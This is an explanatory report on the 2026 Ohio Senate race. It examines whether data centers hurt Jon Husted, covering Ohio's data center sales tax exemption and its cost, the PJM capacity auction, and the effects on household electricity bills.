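# Data Centers as a Liability in the 2026 Ohio Senate Race

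## The seat, the candidates and what was at stake

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, sent AI companies a memo about the race in Ohio, where Republican Jon Husted was defending his seat. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to ABC News, which obtained a copy of the memo (*Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio*, 2026). Husted lost on November 3 by about five percentage points to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had spent the summer attacking him over data centers.

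The loss alone does not prove the committee right. Brown was one of the best-known politicians in the state, the Republican president had become unpopular, and Husted had never run for the Senate before. Any of these could lose a party a seat, even if data centers played no part.

### Why Ohio voted on this seat in 2026

JD Vance won the seat in 2022 for a six-year term ending in January 2029, then resigned in January 2025 to become vice president. The state law that applied at the time, the Ohio Revised Code's *Filling vacancy in United States Senate*, required the governor to appoint a replacement immediately. Voters would choose someone to finish the term at the next regular state election more than 180 days after the vacancy, and the appointee would serve until December 15 after that election. The law ruled out a special election only if the term would end within a year after the regular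 election.

Ohio holds its regular state elections in November of even-numbered years, so the first qualifying election was on November 3, 2026. Vance's term still had more than two years to run then, so the exception did not apply.

Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, appointed Husted, then his lieutenant governor, to the seat. Husted had to win in 2026 to keep it and again in 2028 to get a full term, as the Marietta Times explained in *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington* (2026). He had 21 months to build a Senate record before facing voters, while most senators have six years. Most of the record voters could judge therefore came from his years in state government, and Brown attacked him on it.

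Brown cannot take the seat yet. Ohio's secretary of state certified the results on December 4, according to the VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026), but Husted's appointment lasts until December 15. Brown told supporters in a newsletter post, *Answering your questions* (2026), that he could take the oath in mid-December at the earliest, and only if the Senate was still in session. Otherwise he would start on January 3 with the other new senators. He must run again in 2028 to keep the seat, so both parties have a practical reason to care about what decided the 2026 race.

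### The candidates

Husted, who is 59, entered the Ohio House of Representatives in 2001 and became its speaker four years later. After a short time in the state senate, he served two terms as secretary of state, the official who oversees Ohio's elections. As lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, he helped bring data centers to Ohio. He was the front-runner to succeed DeWine as governor when the Senate appointment came up, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live Results* (2026), an Associated Press report on the state's primaries. The Senate race he entered instead turned out to be much harder.

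Brown's career is longer. He entered the Ohio House in 1975, in his early twenties, and served two terms as secretary of state in the 1980s. He then spent 14 years in the US House and 18 in the Senate, where he built his reputation on labor, manufacturing and what he calls the "dignity of work". He first won a Senate seat in 2006 by beating the Republican incumbent, Mike DeWine, who later appointed Husted.

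Brown lost that seat in 2024 to Bernie Moreno, a Republican businessman, by 50.1 percent to 46.5. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points on the same day, so Brown's margin was 7.6 points better than that of his party's presidential candidate. Stevenson (2026) wrote in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* that this gap helped persuade Democrats that Brown could still win in Ohio where a newer candidate could not. The gap also matters for the memo's claim, because a candidate who starts that far ahead of his party needs less help from any one issue.

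Stevenson also described the race as a contest between two kinds of incumbent, since Husted held the office but Brown had far more experience in it. In a Bowling Green State University poll that September, a quarter of likely voters mistakenly thought Brown was the sitting senator.

In the primaries on May 5, 2026, Husted ran unopposed and Brown took 89 percent of the vote against Ron Kincaid, whom Fox News (2026) described as an IT professional and Special Olympics coach. A Libertarian, Bill Redpath, and an independent, Greg Levy, were also on the ballot in November.

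The primary-night statements show what the two campaigns expected to argue about. Brown told his supporters that nobody in the Senate was standing up to "these corporations who raise your prices". Husted replied that Brown had spent 32 years in Washington creating the problems he now complained of. The report that PBS NewsHour carried covers the Senate race, the governor's race and half a dozen House primaries, but never mentions data centers. That is weak evidence, since a results story leaves out a great deal, but it fits with other reporting. Gearino (2026) wrote in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* that the issue had "barely registered with candidates" in 2025.

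By September, the argument over one huge data center project in southeastern Ohio had come to dominate the race, according to the Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). On election night, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) named both affordability and data center expansion as the issues that had weighed heavily in the campaign. The two issues fit together because Brown had been talking about corporations and prices since the spring, and data centers gave him a visible local example.

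### Control of the Senate

Republicans went into the election with 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Democrats, with the two independents who caucus with them, had 47. Republicans would have kept control of a 50–50 Senate because Vice President Vance could break ties. Democrats therefore needed 51 seats for a majority, a net gain of four.

Ohio was not an obvious place to find one of the four. The state voted for Barack Obama twice, but Trump won it by about 8 points in both 2016 and 2020, and by 11.2 points in 2024. Republicans held every statewide executive office and large majorities in both legislative chambers. In an ordinary year, a Republican with Husted's résumé would have expected to win.

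David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that Ohio might be the most important Senate race in the country. His reason was unrelated to data centers: "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." In his view, the president had thrown away Republicans' usual advantage in the state. The Associated Press had pointed in May to the war in Iran and the rising cost of living as drags on the president's standing. Niven's account and the NRSC's differ on what mattered most, but they are not strictly incompatible, because an unpopular president can make a race close and a local issue can then decide it.

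The uncertain outcome attracted heavy spending. By the primary, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money if it acts independently of the candidate), had pledged $79 million to defend Husted. Total advertising spending later passed $500 million, according to Columbus Dispatch reporting that Stevenson cites. The candidates' campaigns had spent a combined $80 million or so by mid-October, so most of the advertising money must have come from outside groups.

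Unlike a super PAC, the NRSC is the official campaign arm of the Republican senators. It recruits candidates, raises money for them, commissions polls and buys advertising. It was therefore in a position to know when it told AI companies in an August memo that its private polling had the race in a "dead heat". But the AI industry had already put millions of dollars into congressional races that year, as ABC News noted, and a party committee that wants the industry's help has a strong reason to tell it that its data centers are the problem. The claim may still be true, but the committee's motive is a reason to look for support outside the memo.

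Democrats did not need Ohio to win the Senate majority. CBS News projected on election night that they would take the chamber (*Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). Once Alaska was settled, they had 56 seats, counting the two independents (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, 2026). They would have had 55 if Husted had won. Nobody knew this in August, and both parties spent the autumn treating Ohio as a seat that could decide the majority.

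The size of that victory also makes the memo's claim harder to test. Democrats gained seats in many states, including some that Trump had carried, so a Republican who lost that year may have lost for the same reasons as the other Republicans who did.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computer servers. Companies have used them for decades to store files and run websites. The large new ones mostly hold specialized chips for training AI models and running them to answer people's requests. ABC News described the typical facility as holding thousands of servers and needing "tremendous amounts of land, water for cooling, and energy", with few long-term workers for its size. People in Ohio complained about each of these features.

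Electricity is the largest of these. An older data center might draw from a few megawatts to a few dozen. Developers now plan AI campuses that draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. An American home uses a little over one kilowatt on average, so a one-gigawatt campus at full capacity would use about as much power as 800,000 homes, far more than there are in the city of Columbus. The local grid was not built for a customer that uses this much power day and night, so somebody has to pay for new power plants and transmission lines, and people who live nearby tend to suspect that it will be them.

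Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and data centers often use water to remove it. One common method is to let water evaporate, which cools well but uses the water up. Another is to pump the same liquid around a closed loop and chill it mechanically, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. A developer can therefore often promise to use very little water, and can keep that promise, but the data center may need more electricity as a result.

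The two sides often talked past each other about jobs. Building a large campus takes electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and equipment operators, sometimes more than a thousand people at once and sometimes for years. Because computers do the work once it opens, a data center may then need only a few dozen people, or perhaps a couple of hundred, to replace failed parts, maintain the power and cooling equipment, and guard the gates. The engineers who write the software can work from another state. A car factory of the same size needs thousands of people every working day.

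Trump said at a White House event on August 19 that any mayor or governor should want a data center "because the jobs are enormous". There was some truth to this for the construction phase, but critics had a point that the buildings employ hardly anyone once they are finished. The difference matters most to the building trades unions, whose members do the construction work, and they split their endorsements. Several locals of the operating engineers and boilermakers backed Husted, while the electricians' and pipefitters' unions backed Brown.

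Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most of any state, according to figures ABC News took from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential utility customers. The ranking is only a rough guide, because it depends on what is counted as one data center and lists can easily differ by a place. A small server building also counts the same as a campus that uses as much power as a city.

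The project the Times Leader had in mind, Ports Pike, is at the far end of that range. It is a data center and gas power complex that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI on federal land in Pike County, and it is among the largest such projects in the world. It would add enormously to Ohio's demand for electricity while barely changing the number of data centers in the state.

Opposition was not limited to people who lived near a data center. In a Gallup poll that spring, which ABC News cited in its story on the memo, 71 percent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their own area. The figure is national, and it measures attitudes toward construction rather than voting. Still, it suggests that most voters already disliked data centers and that Brown had to persuade them Husted was to blame for the ones in Ohio.

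## How Ohio and Jon Husted courted data centers, up to 2025

Ohio attracted data centers with a tax break that the legislature passed in 2011, eight years before Husted became lieutenant governor. He then spent six years promoting the projects that used it, and in 2026 Brown held him responsible for the cost. Legislators wrote the tax break and a state board awarded it, so how fair Brown's criticism is depends on what Husted himself did.

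### How the tax break works

Ohio charges a 5.75 percent sales tax on most goods, and counties and transit agencies add their own. A matching use tax applies to goods that a business buys elsewhere and brings into Ohio, so a company cannot avoid the tax by ordering its servers from another state. The data center tax break removes both taxes, which saves a great deal for a business that spends most of its money on equipment and has to keep replacing it.

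The legislature created the break in the 2011 state budget. To qualify, a company had to invest at least $100 million and keep an annual payroll of at least $5 million for the project. *Analysis of Enacted Budget*, by the legislature's research staff at the Legislative Service Commission, put the potential loss to the state at "several millions of dollars".

Two years later the legislature made the tax break much easier to get, according to the law firm Vorys' *Expanded Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption in House Bill 59*. The payroll requirement fell to $1.5 million, which a data center could meet with about 20 workers earning $75,000 each. Companies did not have to meet it until the third year. Businesses sharing a building could combine their investments and payrolls to reach the thresholds, and landlords who only rented out space for servers became eligible.

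The 2017 budget loosened the rules again, but only slightly, giving some companies six years instead of five to reach $100 million in investment. According to the Legislative Service Commission's *Am. Sub. H.B. 49* analysis, the extra year applied only to projects begun in 2013. In 2026, Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic congresswoman from Toledo, ran an ad that blamed her opponent for more than $2 billion in data center tax breaks. The ad cited his vote for the 2017 budget, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics*, but an extra year for projects begun in 2013 cannot explain a sum that large.

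A company that wants the break applies to the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, a state board. Under the current law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175*, the tax commissioner and the director of development each review what the project would do for the economy of the state and the local area. The board can then sign an agreement if it finds that:

1. The project will increase payroll and the income tax withheld from it.
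2. The company is financially sound and able to complete the project.
3. The company intends to keep the site running for the whole term, and is able to.
4. The exemption is "a major factor" in the company's decision to go ahead.

The agreement sets the exemption's length and percentage, up to 100 percent. The company must report each year on its jobs and investment. If it breaks the terms, the board can reduce the exemption. If it closes the site permanently, the board can end the agreement and require it to pay some or all of the exempted tax.

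The exemption covers servers, cooling systems, building materials, delivery, installation, repairs and equipment for generating electricity. When developers began planning their own gas power plants, a tax department spokeswoman told Signal Ohio that the exemption would apply to a plant owned by an approved data center. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2013) already exempted generating equipment, though legislators at the time were probably thinking of backup generators. Signal Ohio described the power plants' eligibility as a change.

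The law does not limit the total. The largest agreements cover any facility that Amazon, Meta and Google build anywhere in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to contracts described in WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Until then, the companies can keep building without asking the state for a new exemption, and the more they spend, the more tax revenue the state loses.

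### What Husted decided and what he promoted

Husted was secretary of state in 2011, 2013 and 2017, so he had no vote on creating the tax break or on either expansion. Section 122.175 also gives the lieutenant governor no role in awarding it.

The legislature also did not make the tax break more generous while Husted was lieutenant governor. It amended the section once in those years, in the 2019 budget. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2017) and the current version have the same investment and payroll thresholds, list of exempt purchases and 100 percent ceiling. One difference is that the state budget director no longer reviews applications.

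This history is hard to reconcile with Brown's claim, in WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026), that Husted "pushed the legislature to give" $2.5 billion in subsidies. Legislators approved the break before he took office. Husted may have urged them to keep it, or argued privately for particular awards, but Brown cited no instance of either.

Some of the best-known awards came before Husted became lieutenant governor. In 2014 the state granted Amazon tax incentives worth $81 million for its Hilliard data center, and in 2017 Meta got a tax break worth $37 million over 40 years in New Albany, according to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. Brown himself welcomed Amazon's arrival in 2015.

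Husted often promoted the industry. He led the governor's technology office, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon is investing another $7.8B in Ohio-based cloud computing operations* (2023), and state announcements of large projects included his name alongside DeWine's.

In 2019, a month after Husted took office as lieutenant governor, Google announced a $600 million data center in New Albany with a reported 15-year, $43.5 million sales tax break. Husted said the investment strengthened the case that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". The negotiations had presumably started under the previous governor, John Kasich.

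The next announcements were much larger. In June 2023 Amazon said it would invest $7.8 billion in central Ohio by the end of 2029. Husted said the project made Ohio a critical location for artificial intelligence, according to *Amazon Web Services to Invest $7.8 Billion in Ohio* (2023), a release from JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation. JobsOhio's president expected 230 new direct jobs, or about $34 million of investment per job. A year later, when Google added $2.3 billion, Husted called data centers "essential to our digital lives".

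In December 2024 Amazon announced that it would spend another $10 billion in Ohio. *Amazon Web Services plans $10b spend in Ohio* (Kasler, 2024) reports that Husted expected about $100 billion of data center investment in the state over a decade, and tens of billions more in power plants and transmission lines to supply it. He presented the energy spending as a further benefit to the economy, but did not say in the article who would pay for it.

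Husted left state government the next month for the US Senate, but he kept defending these investments in 2025. He changed his mind about the tax break only in July 2026, when he said the state should stop awarding it.

Brown's ads were therefore accurate that Husted helped bring data centers to Ohio, as a WCPO reporter also concluded. But Brown was wrong when he said on social media that Husted "gave" companies the tax breaks. The Tax Credit Authority signed the agreements, and DeWine had the power to stop a repeal. Husted can still fairly be held to account for the policy, because he was second in command of an administration whose development director reviewed every application, and he publicly took credit for the results.

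### What the break cost

In November 2024 the state tax department estimated that the break would cost $135.8 million in fiscal year 2025. The department based its estimate on historical data, according to a statement by Nickie Antonio, the Ohio Senate's Democratic leader. The actual cost became public only in the spring of 2026. CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* reported that the state had lost about $555 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025. The break had become the state's second-largest sales tax exemption, according to News 5 Cleveland.

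The forecast was for a fiscal year that ended in June 2025, while the actual figures appear to be for calendar years, so the usual comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Averaging the 2024 and 2025 costs gives a rough fiscal-year figure of $1.06 billion, which is still almost eight times the forecast.

If the exemption is complete, the state loses $5.75 in tax on every $100 of purchases, so dividing the lost tax by 0.0575 gives the amount the companies bought. The 2025 figure before rounding was nearly $1.57 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Ohio Gave Tech Giants $2.3 Billion in Tax Breaks*.

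| Year | State sales tax forgone | Exempt purchases at 5.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.55 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2025 | $1.57 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Both years | $2.12 billion | $37.0 billion |

Using the rounded $1.6 billion gives $27.8 billion for 2025 alone, three and a half times the Amazon investment that Husted celebrated in 2023.

The law allows partial exemptions. If companies had been excused from only half the tax, the same loss would imply twice the purchases, or about $55 billion in 2025. But the Deep Dive describes the exemption as 100 percent, and a figure from DeWine supports this. He put data center investment in 2024 and 2025 at roughly $37 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which matches the table. The match is surprisingly close, since investment normally includes land and construction wages, which are not subject to sales tax. DeWine's office may have reached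 its number by the same division, in which case it also assumed a full exemption.

Local governments also lost $166.8 million in 2024, or about 1.7 percent of the purchases in the table. At the same rate, they would have lost around $470 million in 2025. Adding this to the state's loss gives just over $2 billion, which agrees with the total Signal Ohio reported for state and local taxes that year.

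A forecast based on past purchases was bound to miss a boom in which purchases nearly tripled in one year. But Husted's December 2024 prediction of $100 billion was a warning of larger losses. If most of that money was spent on exempt goods, the state would lose up to $5.75 billion over the decade, or $575 million a year. The tax department's estimate, published a month earlier, was less than a quarter of that size.

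The state also had the data to notice, because Section 122.175 requires each company with an exemption to file a return showing the tax it would otherwise have owed. Legislators had less information. The law keeps what companies tell the development department out of the public record, and the annual report it requires has to describe the agreements but doesn't have to give their cost. Even critics relied on the official number. Policy Matters Ohio, a think tank that opposes the exemption, called it a lowball estimate in January 2025, but its *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (March 2026) still put the cost at "more than $140 million a year".

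Brown said on social media that Husted gave $2.5 billion in "out-of-control tax breaks" to fill Ohio with 226 data centers, according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat*. He gave no source or period there. The closest documented total is $2.3 billion, from a development department spreadsheet that two Democratic legislators gave to Signal Ohio. It lists the state's commitments to 18 companies under agreements that run as late as 2058, including about $600 million each for Google, Meta and Amazon.

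The spreadsheet includes a warning that the final cost could be "significantly higher", and the tax figures show that it will be. The state lost $2.12 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, almost as much as the spreadsheet's total for agreements that last up to 40 years. Brown's $2.5 billion is therefore far too low as an estimate of the break's lifetime cost. It also overstates what Husted gave away, because he awarded none of it. The link to 226 data centers is doubtful too, since some of them are probably too small or too old to have qualified.

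### The case for the break

Supporters of the tax break argue that Ohio would lose the projects without it. At least 36 other states have a similar exemption, according to Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. He told Signal Ohio that suspending Ohio's exemption would put the state at a disadvantage to all of its neighbors. Matt Szollosi, who heads the state building trades' political organization, made the same argument to legislators on behalf of construction workers.

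The coalition says data centers added $11.4 billion to Ohio's economy in 2024, supported more than 106,000 jobs and paid more than $1.1 billion in state and local taxes. A study from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that also favors the tax exemption, gives slightly lower figures for output and jobs. Both groups represent companies with an interest in keeping the exemption, but that doesn't mean they invented the numbers.

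Jobs figures in studies of this kind usually include construction and supplier jobs, as well as jobs at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. Far fewer people work at the data centers themselves. In the state's spreadsheet, Amazon promised 1,058 jobs, though some may be tied more to its retail business. The other facilities promised an average of about 30 each.

The tax figure is more useful because it can be compared with the cost of the exemption. In 2024 data centers paid $1.1 billion in taxes, more than the approximately $720 million in state and local sales tax that the exemption saved them. In 2025 the exemption was worth about $2 billion. Taxes paid would have had to nearly double to match that, and the coalition's figures stop at 2024, so they don't show whether this happened.

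Whether the tax break is a good deal depends on what the companies would have done without it, which neither comparison shows. If a company would have built in Indiana instead, Ohio lost no sales tax by exempting it and gained whatever income and property tax the project brought. If the company would have come to Ohio anyway, the state gave up sales tax it would have collected. Matt Huffman, the Republican speaker of the Ohio House, said many of the companies were "already coming here to build these data centers anyway" (quoted in Baram, 2026).

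The tax exemption probably explains some of Ohio's data center growth, but not all of it. Companies also choose sites for land, power and fiber-optic connections, and a company that has already built several campuses in central Ohio has reasons to add another. But the 5.75 percent state sales tax on a $10 billion purchase is $575 million, enough to make any company consider a neighboring state. Before each award, the Tax Credit Authority must by law determine that the exemption is a major factor in the company's decision. However, its agreements with the three largest companies cover campuses that nobody had planned when the board signed them, so it cannot have made that judgment for each of those campuses.

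### The 2025 repeal vote and the veto

In the summer of 2025, before they knew the exemption's real cost, Republican legislators put a repeal in the state's two-year budget. It would have stopped the state from offering the exemption in new agreements but left existing ones alone.

DeWine signed the budget but vetoed that line. In his veto message, quoted in the Journal-News' *Gov. DeWine, Ohio lawmakers back legislative push to address data centers*, he called the exemption "important as Ohio competes with other states for technology jobs and capital investment". He also said the state had to stay at the forefront of fields such as artificial intelligence. Husted had made much the same case for six years, but he was in Washington by then and had no formal part in the vote or the veto.

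The official estimate at the time was still about $136 million a year, but the tax break DeWine was defending was costing the state more than ten times as much. He paused new awards in May 2026, after the real figure became public. Even if he had signed the repeal, it would have saved little of the $1.6 billion lost in 2025, because Amazon, Meta and Google already had agreements that would have continued to cover everything they built.

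## What data centers did to Ohio's electricity bills

Both Senate candidates said data centers should pay for their own electricity, but they disagreed about how much of that cost Ohio households were already paying. This became the main factual dispute of the campaign.

The average Ohio electricity bill grew by more than 53 percent between June 2021 and June 2026, according to figures that Sivaraman took from the Electricity Price Hub, a database that the news site Heatmap runs with MIT. Nationally, electricity rates rose by about 33 percent over five years. Bills, unlike rates, also depend on how much power a household uses, but usage is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

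Most of the increase since 2015 came after 2021. *Electric bills hit new highs across Ohio, state data shows* (Zuckerman, 2026) reported that the average July bill was 12 percent higher than a year earlier and 62 percent higher than in 2015. Bills rose 53 percent in the last five years, which implies that they rose only about 6 percent between 2015 and 2021.

Columbus, whose suburbs have many of the state's largest data centers, had the highest July bill of the six cities in Zuckerman's article, at $198.53. But the Columbus bill was about a dollar higher in May 2024, a year before customers began paying the higher capacity prices that critics blame on data centers. Other causes had therefore already pushed bills that high.

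The think tank Third Way found in *Electric Is Out of Control* that a typical monthly bill from AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of the rest of the state, rose from about $100 to about $150 in five years. (The state's figures are higher, probably because they assume more usage.) About half of the bill now pays for the electricity itself, and the other half pays for delivering it. Supply rates doubled over the period, while delivery charges rose by a little more than 20 percent. These figures imply that supply accounts for roughly $37 of the $50 increase and delivery for roughly $13.

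### The capacity auction

Data centers have affected the supply half of the bill mainly through PJM, which runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market for Ohio and all or part of 12 other states. PJM's market pays power plants for the electricity they generate and for committing to be available when demand is highest. The price for that commitment is called the capacity price.

PJM sets the price in an auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a safety margin, and accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough. Every selected plant receives the same price, normally that of the most expensive accepted offer. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay according to how much power their customers use at the peak and pass the cost on to those customers.

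A new data center raises the forecast, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Because the higher price applies to all the capacity it buys, a household pays more even if its own usage hasn't changed.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, approves the auction rules. Ohio's governor had some influence because PJM agreed on a price cap with the governors of its 13 states. Neither the state's utility regulator nor a US senator sets the auction price.

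The table shows what happened to it. Each year runs from June to May.

| Year | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Monthly cost at 3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | – | $2.64 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | $24.63 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | $30.04 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $30.43 |
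| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $29.66 |

The prices come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and PJM (2026) gives the same figures for the last two auctions. Capacity had cost $140 in 2021/22, and the first price in the table was unusually low, so part of the jump the following June was a return to more normal prices.

The data center estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It recalculated each auction without the data centers in the demand forecast and compared the total charges. Over the four auctions, the difference was $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent of the total customers were charged (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). The company's annual report, Monitoring Analytics (2026), describes the 2027/28 effect as a 65.5 percent increase, which is the $6.5 billion in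 the table measured against what the total would have been without data centers.

The last three auctions all hit the price cap, which limited how much any extra demand could add, so the falling percentages don't mean that data centers were becoming less important. Without the cap, the 2027/28 price would have been $529.80, according to PJM figures in Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). PJM also raised its forecast of peak demand for that year by 5,250 megawatts, of which 5,100 were due to data centers.

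About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers that hadn't been built at the time of the auction, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so buying it for unbuilt data centers isn't a mistake in itself. But if the data centers never open, customers will have paid for power plants to stand ready for them. RTO Insider, which covers electricity markets, points out that PJM's forecasts rely on imprecise estimates from utilities. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* describes similar criticism of the forecasts for Ohio.

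The monitor's estimates are the best available, but they come with two caveats. RTO Insider quotes the monitor as saying that supply might eventually have become tight without data centers, but more slowly, giving the market time to respond. PJM notes that the auction total differs from what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

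The $29.4 billion also overstates what Ohio voters had paid by November 2026. About $17 billion of it was still to come, because customers were only five months into the 2026/27 price and the prices for the next two years had not taken effect. The total also covers a region of 67 million people, fewer than one in five of whom are Ohioans.

The most important caveat for the campaign is that the price is set regionally. Virginia has far more data centers than Ohio, and they raise the price in Ohio too. If Husted had kept every data center out of Ohio, households there would still have faced most of the increase, and possibly all of it in the years when the price hit the cap.

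### What it cost a household

The last column of the table is for a household that uses 3 kilowatts when demand on PJM's grid is at its peak, usually on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning running. Three kilowatts is 0.003 megawatts. Multiplying that by the daily price and by 365, then dividing by 12, gives the monthly cost:

- **2024/25:** 0.003 × $28.92 × 365 ÷ 12 = $2.64
- **2026/27:** 0.003 × $329.17 × 365 ÷ 12 = $30.04

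The household therefore paid about $27 a month more for capacity in the summer of 2026 than two years earlier. This estimate is simplified, since PJM adjusts each customer's share for reserves, and a household with a fixed-price contract may not see the increase until the contract ends.

If data centers' share of this household's cost was the same as their share of total charges, they added about $15.60 a month in 2025/26 and $13.50 in 2026/27. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the monitor's estimate includes some capacity that data centers use and pay for themselves.

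A second estimate from the monitor is similar. In the first half of 2026, data centers' effect on capacity charges added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour, bringing the total cost per megawatt-hour to $114.50. At that rate, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid an extra $10 a month. Households use more of their power at peak times than data centers do, so their share of the capacity cost should be somewhat higher than this average.

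A reasonable estimate is therefore that data centers add $10 to $15 a month through capacity costs alone, or 20 to 30 percent of the $50 increase in AEP Ohio bills that Third Way found. That is a large share for one industry, but most of the increase has other causes.

Nobody outside the utilities and their suppliers can check this against actual bills. In Resources for the Future's *Mapping Electricity Prices across the Country, with Zehra Khan and Lauren Sidner*, Sidner, one of the researchers behind the Electricity Price Hub, complained that utilities' default supply rates don't show how much of the cost is for capacity and how much is for energy. She called on state regulators to require that breakdown.

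### Power lines

A large data center usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission grid, and the utility may have to build new lines and substations to reach it. *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) put the cost of these connections at $4.3 billion for 130 projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on energy and the environment, found that utilities passed the entire connection cost on to their customers in more than 95 percent of the projects.

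Ohio had 37 of the projects, at a cost of $1.3 billion. The project entries in *Connection Costs* (Jacobs, 2025) add up to $1.25 billion for AEP and $45 million for FirstEnergy's transmission company, which serves northern Ohio. Unlike capacity costs, these costs stay in the utility's own transmission zone, so a family in Cleveland pays almost nothing for the lines to data centers near Columbus.

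The utility decides what to build and includes it in a local plan. PJM adds that plan to its regional one, and the utility then recovers the cost through transmission rates that FERC regulates. State regulators usually have little say over these rates. Utility Dive reports that Jacobs calls this a "regulatory gap" because no regulator asks whether the customer who needs the line should pay for it.

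Customers pay for a transmission line over decades, so only a fraction of its cost reaches household bills each year. If customers pay 12 percent of the construction cost annually, AEP's projects would cost them $150 million a year. Peak demand was roughly 9,400 megawatts in 2023, according to AEP testimony reported by News From The States. On that basis, a household using 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $4 a month. It would pay less if AEP's customers in other states shared the cost, or once the new data centers began paying transmission charges themselves.

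Much of this cost had probably not reached bills by the election either, since utilities generally charge for lines after they build them. Across PJM, transmission costs per megawatt-hour rose by only 5.6 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But more costs are coming. Jacobs (2025) later found another $3 billion of connection costs in 2025.

The total is somewhat uncertain because Jacobs searched for projects that served a single large new customer, and the filings often but not always identified that customer as a data center. Some of the smaller projects may be for factories.

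### Local distribution

The last part of the grid is the network of poles, wires and transformers that brings power to homes. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), whose members the governor appoints, decides what utilities can charge for it.

Distribution charges are the least important of the three routes. Large data centers make little use of local wires, and PUCO has kept recent increases small. AEP Ohio requested another $97 million a year in distribution revenue, and PUCO approved $11 million, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). AEP Ohio has about 1.5 million customers, so even if households paid all of it, the increase would average about 60 cents a month. In the same decision, PUCO approved a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers.

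### The other causes

Fuel is the biggest of the other causes. According to the monitor, the total wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Energy, meaning the electricity itself, accounted for $23.47 of the increase, and capacity for $13.22. Energy was especially expensive in January, probably because of cold weather and the price of natural gas. It cost $155 per megawatt-hour that month, then fell to $40 in March.

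Gas prices affect electricity bills because gas plants often set the price of electricity. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says armed conflicts and exports of liquefied natural gas have made cheap gas less dependable for American power plants. Its *Caught in the Current* (2026) cites the war in Iran as another source of uncertainty and finds nothing likely to bring prices down much in the near future.

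Data centers may have raised energy prices as well. Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they had, but the firm's published estimate covers only capacity. Total electricity use in PJM grew by 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026, while energy costs per megawatt-hour rose by 48 percent. A small increase in demand can have a large effect when supplies are tight, but data centers seem unlikely to explain most of a jump that size.

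Plant closures have also reduced supply. In the July 2026 auction, PJM had 2,941 fewer megawatts of coal capacity than in the previous one, mainly because owners had closed the plants or converted them to gas. New plants and upgrades to old ones added only 525 megawatts. PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. Supply and demand both contribute to a shortage like this, and the monitor attributes to data centers the full cost of adding their demand to a system that was already losing plants.

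Utilities are also replacing old equipment at higher prices than they paid for it, which raises delivery charges whether or not anyone builds a data center. This probably explains much of the $13 increase in the delivery half of AEP Ohio's bills.

House Bill 6, a 2019 state law at the center of a bribery case, added much less to bills. It made customers subsidize two old coal plants, one of them in Indiana, but capped the charge at $1.50 a month per household. Legislators ended the charge in 2025. They had already repealed the law's larger subsidy, for two nuclear plants, before customers paid it. The law also ended the state's energy efficiency requirements, which may have led some households to use more power, though the effect on bills is hard to estimate.

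### Could data centers lower bills?

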